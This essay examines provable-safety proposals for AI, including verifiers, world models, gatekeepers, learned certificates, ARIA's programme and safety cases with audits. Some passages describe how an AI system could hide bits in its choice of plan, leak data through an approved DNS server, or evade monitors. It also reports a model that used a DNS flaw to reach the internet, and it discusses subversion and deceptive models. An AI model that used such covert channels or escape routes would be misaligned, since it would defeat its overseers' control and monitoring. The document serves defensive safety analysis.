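For strong guarantees, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier of grade 8 or above. A grade 8 verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. Ordinary testing, including automated attempts to provoke failures, reaches grade 5 at most.

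A specification that ranks higher on its scale can require a more detailed world model. The rule about payments over £100 needs almost no world model, because it holds whatever happens outside the layer, but it is only a hand-written rule about a limited property. A rule that no payment may harm the company would rank higher as a specification, but to check it, the verifier would need a model of the company's suppliers, customers and finances.

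### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that building general AI to meet proven requirements is the only way to guarantee that people can control it. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People also don't need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. They cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

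Their plan would build checks into machines everywhere. Programs would carry proofs that they meet a specification, and processors would run only programs that have such a proof. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would make similar checks. Most of the other methods don't stop people from running a downloaded model on their own computers, but this plan would block any model that came without a proof. However, every maker of powerful hardware in the world would have to follow the same standard, and the standard wouldn't affect chips that people already own.

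If a "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, then almost by definition only a proof can provide one. The more practical claim is that malicious AI systems will very likely find a vulnerability in any system that has no proof of safety. That is a reasonable expectation for an operating system with tens of thousands of bugs, but it isn't true of every program. A program that misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false may be safe, even though nobody has proved that it is.

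A proof also shows only that an action is impossible in the mathematical model of the system. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes the aim as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics". Proofs about the physical machine would have to cover hardware faults that software can cause, such as Rowhammer.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. Someone must first write the requirements, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep that job, with help from AI. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

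### When the world model is wrong

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer the main objections to the framework. One of the two most substantial critiques Ammann knew of was Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

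A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong. Perhaps the engineers didn't know that the lifts run off the same generator. If the model is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing, and harm could be certain. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

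The guarantee is only about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the proof's figure of one in a million. Improving the proof's figure to one in a billion would still leave the guarantee at about 1%. The engineers can improve the guarantee much more by finding out about the lifts.

Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in the model, where the model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. After *n* steps, the chance that the policy has met the specification in the real world is at least

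(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in 10,000 per hour, this is 99.8% after a day but only 42% after a year.

They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the certificate gives the weaker figure. This makes the guarantee accurate but no stronger. Engineers can strengthen it by widening the ranges in the model, which makes the model less likely to be wrong. Ammann calls the goal a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. Such a model doesn't need to predict an exact temperature if it can set a correct upper limit of 50 degrees. This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world, because a range can be enough.

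With wider ranges, the verifier can certify fewer actions. If the engineers allow for the rest of the hospital using up to 400 kW, the worst case is 520 kW before anyone turns on the scanner, so the verifier can't certify even leaving everything as it is.

Monitoring can help, because the hospital's meters show when the load leaves its predicted range. Ammann describes a design that combines such checks with a simple backup controller. Suppose the hospital is running on its battery, the agent can drain at most 5% of its capacity in ten minutes, and the backup controller needs 10% to disconnect less urgent wards safely. Every ten minutes, the gatekeeper calculates how low the charge could fall over the next two ten-minute steps. If the charge is 18%, it could fall to 8%, which is too low for a safe recovery, so the gatekeeper hands control to the backup at the next step, while at least 13%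 remains.

With this design, the agent can run for months on predictions that cover only 20 minutes each. But one fault can affect both controllers. If the battery meter reads 10 percentage points too high, the backup will take over when only 3% is left.

One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and argues that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The objection to monitoring is weak because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring helps test that. Whether a useful overapproximation is feasible depends on what is being modeled. Engineers can put a reliable upper limit on the electrical load in a ward, but a limit on what an economy will do is much harder to justify.

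Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a system can predict the world well enough to do that, an accurate world model must be possible. This may be true, but people might not be able to read or check the AI's model. A safety model also has to cover every plan an attacker might choose, whereas the attacker needs to predict only one plan that works.

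### People in the world model

Many harmful effects depend on how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the model a set of things each person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

This works well at the hospital. The model can include the possibility that nurses turn on any equipment in their ward at any moment, because the wiring limits the total load whatever they choose. It fails for a chatbot that answers questions about toxins. A reader might poison someone, so the verifier couldn't certify any answer that would help them do it.

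Manipulation is just as difficult to rule out. Ammann intends the framework for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it.

The framework mostly avoids free conversation with the AI system, but the system might still hide a message in its choice of plan. If 1,024 schedules for the generator all pass the verifier, choosing one can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so the specification would need extra rules to select one, such as the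 lowest fuel cost and then the earliest start. Even then, a system could convey up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 requests.

### Proving a DNA sequence harmless

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the exact specification. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. Under their proposed safeguards, AI would synthesise a biochemical design only if it was "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would run only with a proof of safety.

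In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds responds that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does, and a proof would also have to include quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds isn't against formal verification in general. Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use.

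Omohundro later replied that he and Tegmark meant for a group such as a biosafety board, not a machine, to work out which sequences are safe. The group would list the approved sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser can make only those. That is a much easier specification than the one in the 2023 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds. They mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and they imagine an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

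Ammann suggests a specification between these extremes. To infect a person, a virus has to enter human cells. A verifier could therefore pair each protein that a sequence codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could help a virus enter. It would need to model only a patch of cell surface with a radius of 100 nanometres, not the whole body. If no pair allows entry, the sequence can't produce an infectious virus.

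| Specification | What a proof would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless to people | A model of human biology | Far beyond current science |
| No protein it codes for helps a virus enter human cells | A reliable model of every pair of proteins | Blocks some gene therapies and doesn't cover toxins |
| It isn't on a list of dangerous sequences | A correct comparison with the list | Allows dangers nobody has listed |
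| It is on a list of approved sequences | A correct comparison with the list | Blocks all new research until someone approves it |

Ammann accepts that the cell-entry check is too hard for current methods. The list-based rules are feasible now, and SecureDNA's screening already resembles the rule about dangerous sequences. These rules are feasible because experts make the biological judgments before the proof begins, when they decide what to put on the list. If the experts approve a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it as specified.

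Hatfield-Dodds was therefore right about the paper's wording. Omohundro's narrower version avoids the objection but protects against less. An approved sequence may still be useful to someone with harmful intentions, and checking it against a list can't detect that.

### What researchers can prove about trained networks

The hospital's gatekeeper doesn't inspect the agent's neural network. Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody could usefully verify a network that large, because even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools. Omohundro agrees that these methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and gives this as his reason for placing gatekeepers outside them.

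A tiny network shows why size is such a problem. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 3 and calculates:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)

*output* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The quickest method is to find the range of each part. *h*₁ is between 0 and 3 and *h*₂ is between 0 and 2, so the output must be between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary separately.

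Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If *x* is at most 1, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is more than 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. So the property holds for every input, including numbers no tester would try.

Each "max" has two possible states, so a network with 300 of them could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools use rough ranges where those are good enough and split cases only where necessary. They can therefore handle much larger networks than case-splitting alone could, but the computation required can still grow very quickly.

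Rounding causes another difficulty. On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof that treats a network's numbers as exact may give no useful information about the network that actually runs.

People must also be able to express the property in terms of inputs and outputs, as in "the controller never requests more than 500 kW." Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification about outcomes also needs a world model, so even a perfect verifier for networks couldn't prove by itself that a reply is harmless.

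Another approach is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark describes a toy example from work with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated method to study it and write a Python program that did the same job. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data, using Dafny, the language in which Moon and Varshney verified their agent framework.

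The proof applies to the extracted program, so a user benefits from the proof only by running that program instead of the network. Addition also has a short, exact specification that people already knew, while nobody has one for answering a toxicology student well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, developers will have a reason to keep using the network.

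Random sampling can limit the estimated chance of a harmful reply without analysis of the network's internals, but the resulting bounds are much weaker than the guarantees in engineering. In the method of Nazeri and colleagues, 1,000 harmless replies to one prompt gave an upper limit of about 0.5% on that chance, at 99% confidence. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take roughly 4.6 million samples, all harmless, and the result would still apply only to that prompt.

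### Learned certificates for controllers

Formal verification looks more promising for networks that control physical equipment. Engineers can look for a certificate, an easily checked mathematical function whose existence proves the property they want, instead of analysing everything a controller might do over a year.

Suppose a network controls the frequency of a small electricity grid, which has to stay within 0.2 hertz of its target. Let *d* be the distance from the target. The engineers establish that in each step the controller at least halves this distance, and that outside disturbances add at most 0.05 hertz:

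*next d* ≤ 0.5*d* + 0.05

If *d* is at most 0.2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.15. A grid that starts within the limit therefore stays within it after one step, and so after any number of steps. The proof doesn't require predicting each disturbance.

The certificate here is the distance *d*, but in a large grid with many generators, a suitable certificate can be a function too complicated for anyone to write by hand. Ammann describes training a neural network to find one and using a small trusted checker to confirm that it works. The network doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker will reject a bad certificate.

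This proves much more than a long series of tests could, but it relies on the same kind of world model as the hospital example. If a storm causes a disturbance of 0.2 hertz instead of 0.05, the distance can rise from 0.2 to 0.3, which is outside the limit, even though the controller behaves exactly as the engineers assumed.

### A narrower claim about bounded domains

Dickson accuses the framework's supporters of promising 0% failure rates for complicated systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, a formal verification researcher now at ARIA, replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the framework doesn't require a 0% failure rate. This is correct for Dalrymple and colleagues, who explicitly allow limits on the probability of harm. The accusation fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they often write about making harm impossible.

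Ammann says the framework suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the result depends on what one particular person does, and Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. It therefore wouldn't cover most of the misuse cases, because both the poisoner and the toxicology student would be using a chatbot.

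The narrower claim is more useful for preventing loss of control. Operators could let a powerful AI system plan how to run a grid without having to trust its goals, provided it can act only through a gatekeeper. Ammann hopes the same methods could produce many such systems for different fields that together cover a wide range of work. But an operator who also wants the AI to explain its plans, negotiate with suppliers or write arbitrary software would need other safeguards for those tasks.

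Replacing general agents with limited tools raises a related problem, because Hatfield-Dodds argues that the difference between a tool and an agent can be as small as a loop. Someone can repeatedly ask a capable tool which action would be best and have a robot carry out each answer. A gatekeeper at the hospital would still block uncertified switches, but it wouldn't stop someone elsewhere from running the same model without a gatekeeper.

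Dickson also argues that AI will help mainly with proofs, while the harder work is writing models and specifications. If that work needs superintelligent AI, help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising cases for human experts to review. So far, there is much stronger evidence that AI can write proofs than that it can write specifications. Language models have proved rules about working software, but the proof checker accepted one rule that was vacuous. Ammann now writes that as proofs become easier to produce, people will need to put more of their effort into auditing specifications and assumptions.

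### ARIA's change of aims

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to put the framework into practice. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the original plan was to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The plan's political aim was to use these demonstrations to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

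In *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the University of Oxford announced that nine research teams would develop methods for quantitative guarantees. ARIA (2025) also invited proposals for the machine-learning part of the programme. Up to five teams would share £1 million in the first phase, and a single organisation would then receive £18 million.

ARIA stopped that £18 million award before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI models had improved faster than expected over the previous year. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs, and plans to release the tools as open source.

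Ammann's programme also cancelled a planned second phase for systems in which software controls physical equipment. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general chat interface. The programme says it changed course because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. It chose to focus first on cybersecurity, including the eight projects funded in 2026. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

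ARIA didn't cite technical failure as a reason for any of these decisions, and it says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. The machine-learning project ended before it could succeed or fail. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper for a general agent could work.

It is stronger evidence about whether people will use gatekeepers widely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that certificates anyone can check would help parties who don't trust one another to cooperate, as inspections have for nuclear treaties. But a gatekeeper restrains only the agents connected to it. If anyone can download a similar model, a poisoner or a careless company can run it without a gatekeeper. This is an even bigger problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan needs a worldwide hardware standard. Securing the software that attackers would target doesn't require their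 cooperation, which helps explain why ARIA put cybersecurity first.

The programme still includes work on physical systems. Its existing projects are continuing to their planned end, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among possible later uses. One team has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. If a gatekeeper based on such models ever controls real deliveries, its operators could measure how often the predictions are wrong instead of assuming a figure such as 1%.

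## Judging a claim that an AI system is proven safe

A hospital deciding whether to use an AI agent may receive a proof about its software, results from trials and a record of the agent's earlier use. A safety case explains how such evidence supports a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used them before AI developers did.

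A safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. For the company whose containment layer limits an agent to £100 of unapproved payments a day, the top claim might be that wrongful payments by the agent will cost at most £5,000 a year.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The layer makes at most £100 of unapproved payments a day | A proof |
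| The agent can't reach the bank any other way | Attempts from inside the system, repeated after every change |
| Managers don't sign fraudulent requests | A trial in which managers receive some fake requests |
| Staff find wrongful payments within 31 days and stop the agent | Monitoring records and drills |

The proof alone isn't enough, because unapproved payments of £100 a day come to £36,500 a year. With the monthly check, the loss from these payments is at most £3,100. That leaves £1,900 for payments that managers sign by mistake, so one fraudulent request for £5,000 would make the top claim false. The company should therefore put more work into the trial with its managers, since a better proof about the layer wouldn't help.

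Aviation has an established way to use proofs alongside other evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. Developers must describe and justify every assumption, and they still have to test the program on the type of computer the aircraft will use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It aims instead for a clear argument that people can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

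According to Stelling and colleagues, an AI safety case is typically an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Proofs about kernels and containment layers support the argument about safeguards, but they don't show what a model can do or is likely to attempt.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

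In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

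OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI wants to review each case. Someone would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run.

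The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. This is especially important for a case that includes a proof, because a proof checker can't detect a new way around the containment layer.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

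By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

### Three claims and their proofs

Suppose a seller makes three claims, each with a valid proof. The claims and proofs are invented.

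| | "This agent cannot send data outside" | "This model gives no uplift to weapon makers" | "This system stays under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | The gateway forwards messages only to three approved addresses | The system sends a reply only after a filter has labelled it safe | The agents produce no output later than 35 seconds after a stop signal |
| Component | The network gateway | The software between the model, the filter and the user | The stop control on the servers that run the model |
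| Main assumptions | The agent has no other route out, and the gateway's settings and hardware are correct | Nobody can reach the model without going through this software | The signal arrives, and no copy runs elsewhere |

The remaining distance to the harm is very different in the three cases.

### "This agent cannot send data outside"

This proof comes closest to supporting its claim, but an approved address can pass data on. Suppose one of the three addresses is a DNS server, which looks up the network addresses of names such as example.com. The agent asks it to find "4821.example.com". The server forwards the question to the computer responsible for example.com, and whoever runs that computer learns the number 4821, even though the agent sent no message to an unapproved address.

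IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model in OpenAI's 20 September incident used a flaw in DNS settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Data can also leave through people, for example when an employee pastes the agent's report into an email. Whether the seller must deal with this depends on what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) warns that a boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer can't control.

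The seller still needs to show what each approved address does with the data it receives, and to keep testing whether data can get out. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. With this kind of evidence, a buyer could accept the claim that the agent's network messages go only to the three addresses, but the seller's wording, "cannot send data outside", would still be too broad.

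### "This model gives no uplift to weapon makers"

Here the proof guarantees that the filter checks every reply, but not that it judges them correctly. If the filter caught 66% of dangerous replies, matching the refusal rate SecureBio found for one OpenAI model, about a third of the dangerous replies would still reach the user, even though the theorem would be true.

The proof therefore leaves almost all of the claim about preventing harm unsupported. The seller would need trials that compare people with and without the model, at every skill level included in "weapon makers". It would also need outside tests of the filter and monitoring for users who spread a dangerous request over many questions. The buyer should ask who ran the tests. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it difficult for others to verify whether a model has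 crossed a threshold.

Controls outside the model can also reduce harm. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a California bill, AB 1864, that would require gene synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Such screening might stop an attack that the model had helped with, but it doesn't show that the model gives no help, so it belongs in a safety case about attacks.

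I would reject the claim "this AI system is proven safe" as worded. At most, the seller could support an estimated upper limit, with a margin of error, on how much the system helps a particular group do a particular task compared with a stated baseline.

### "This system stays under human control"

The stop control resembles OpenAI's "Control Room", which stops further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research task having its own way to shut down.

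Even 35 seconds can be a long time for software. A thousand agents that each take one action per second could take 35,000 actions before they halt. The clock also starts only when someone sends the signal:

*time to halt* = *time to notice* + *time to respond* + 35 seconds

OpenAI's September guidelines limit the middle term by calling for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Engineers could verify this timer as well. With a ten-minute limit, if everyone ignored an alert, the agents would stop within 10 minutes and 35 seconds of it going off.

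The time to notice is much harder to limit, because an agent might hide what it is doing. In November, Apollo Research agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI that bear on this, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning working covertly against their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
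- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will study training data, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors flagged, and will run its own tests. This is the right kind of evidence, but it can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a good result for one model may not apply to the next.

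The seller could defend the claim that operators can halt every agent on these servers within 35 seconds of sending a signal. To claim that the system "stays under human control", the seller would also need evidence that operators notice problems in time, that no copies run elsewhere, and that the hospital can manage without the agents.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose engineers estimate how likely each of the gateway's assumptions is to fail within a year. They give the hardware a 1% chance of failing, the settings 2%, and the assumption that there is no other route out 5%. Then

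P(at least one assumption fails) ≤ 1% + 2% + 5% = 8%

This limit holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 7.8%. If the hardware and settings fail only in cases where there is also another route out, the figure is 5%.

Even a flawless proof would leave the 8% limit unchanged. Halving the chance of another route out would lower the limit to 5.5%, while removing all doubt about the hardware would lower it only to 7%. Engineers can use the calculation to decide which assumption to work on next.

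A failed assumption removes the guarantee, but data leaks only if the agent uses the gap. Monitoring may also catch the attempt. If it catches 90% of attempts whichever assumption has failed, the chance of an undetected leak is at most 0.8%. But a monitor that reads the gateway's log can't see traffic that goes around the gateway. In that case it helps only with the hardware and the settings, and the limit is

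5% + 0.1 × (1% + 2%) = 5.3%

Two layers of protection help much less when the same fault defeats both. OpenAI describes its protections as four layers that reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. An auditor should ask which faults the layers have in common.

The estimates also need to account for an agent that may be trying to escape. Long observes that safety engineers usually focus on harm from intended use rather than adversarial use. A 5% figure based on accidental misconfigurations could be far too low for an agent that tries thousands of escape routes. The 8% also covers only the listed assumptions. thezvi has a similar worry about how OpenAI's guidelines list risks.

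### What laws and auditors ask for

So far, laws have mostly required developers to explain how they manage risk. Stelling and colleagues describe the rules in two jurisdictions:

- **European Union.** Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Those who sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.
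- **California.** Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

Anterola and colleagues add that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. Both laws define these as risks that materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A safety case can use this definition to set the size of the harm it must address, but the definition doesn't specify a maximum acceptable probability for that harm.

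Other measures concern the people who check developers' claims. OpenAI has supported Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, also announced support for two California bills on auditing. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. When Lehane wrote in September, the legislature had passed both bills and they were on their way to the governor.

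The White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed that month is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its agreements with Apollo and three other assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

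Lehane, Stelling and colleagues, and Anterola and colleagues describe frameworks, assessments and audits, but none mentions a legal requirement for formal proof. The UK's AI Security Institute isn't asking for one either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform technical standards.

A developer might still give an auditor a proof. The auditor can run the proof checker independently, whereas a company's private test of dangerous abilities is harder to repeat. The auditor would also need the specification, the list of assumptions, and a way to confirm that the verified program is the one in use. Without these, the auditor could confirm only that some theorem is true.

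An evaluator may see evidence that the public doesn't. Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the reports' conclusions. OpenAI can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that audits of safety cases will stop dangerous releases. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors to face heavy pressure to let development continue and to rely on unprincipled judgements. Companies would then carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

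This objection is strong against the seller's claims about uplift and human control, because the evidence for those claims depends on judgements about people or about models that may behave deceptively. It is weaker against a narrow claim about the gateway, because an auditor can recheck the proof and test its main assumptions. But a company could win approval for the narrow claim and then advertise the broader ones. Auditors can make this harder by publishing, with their verdict, exactly which property the proof covers, for which component and under which assumptions.
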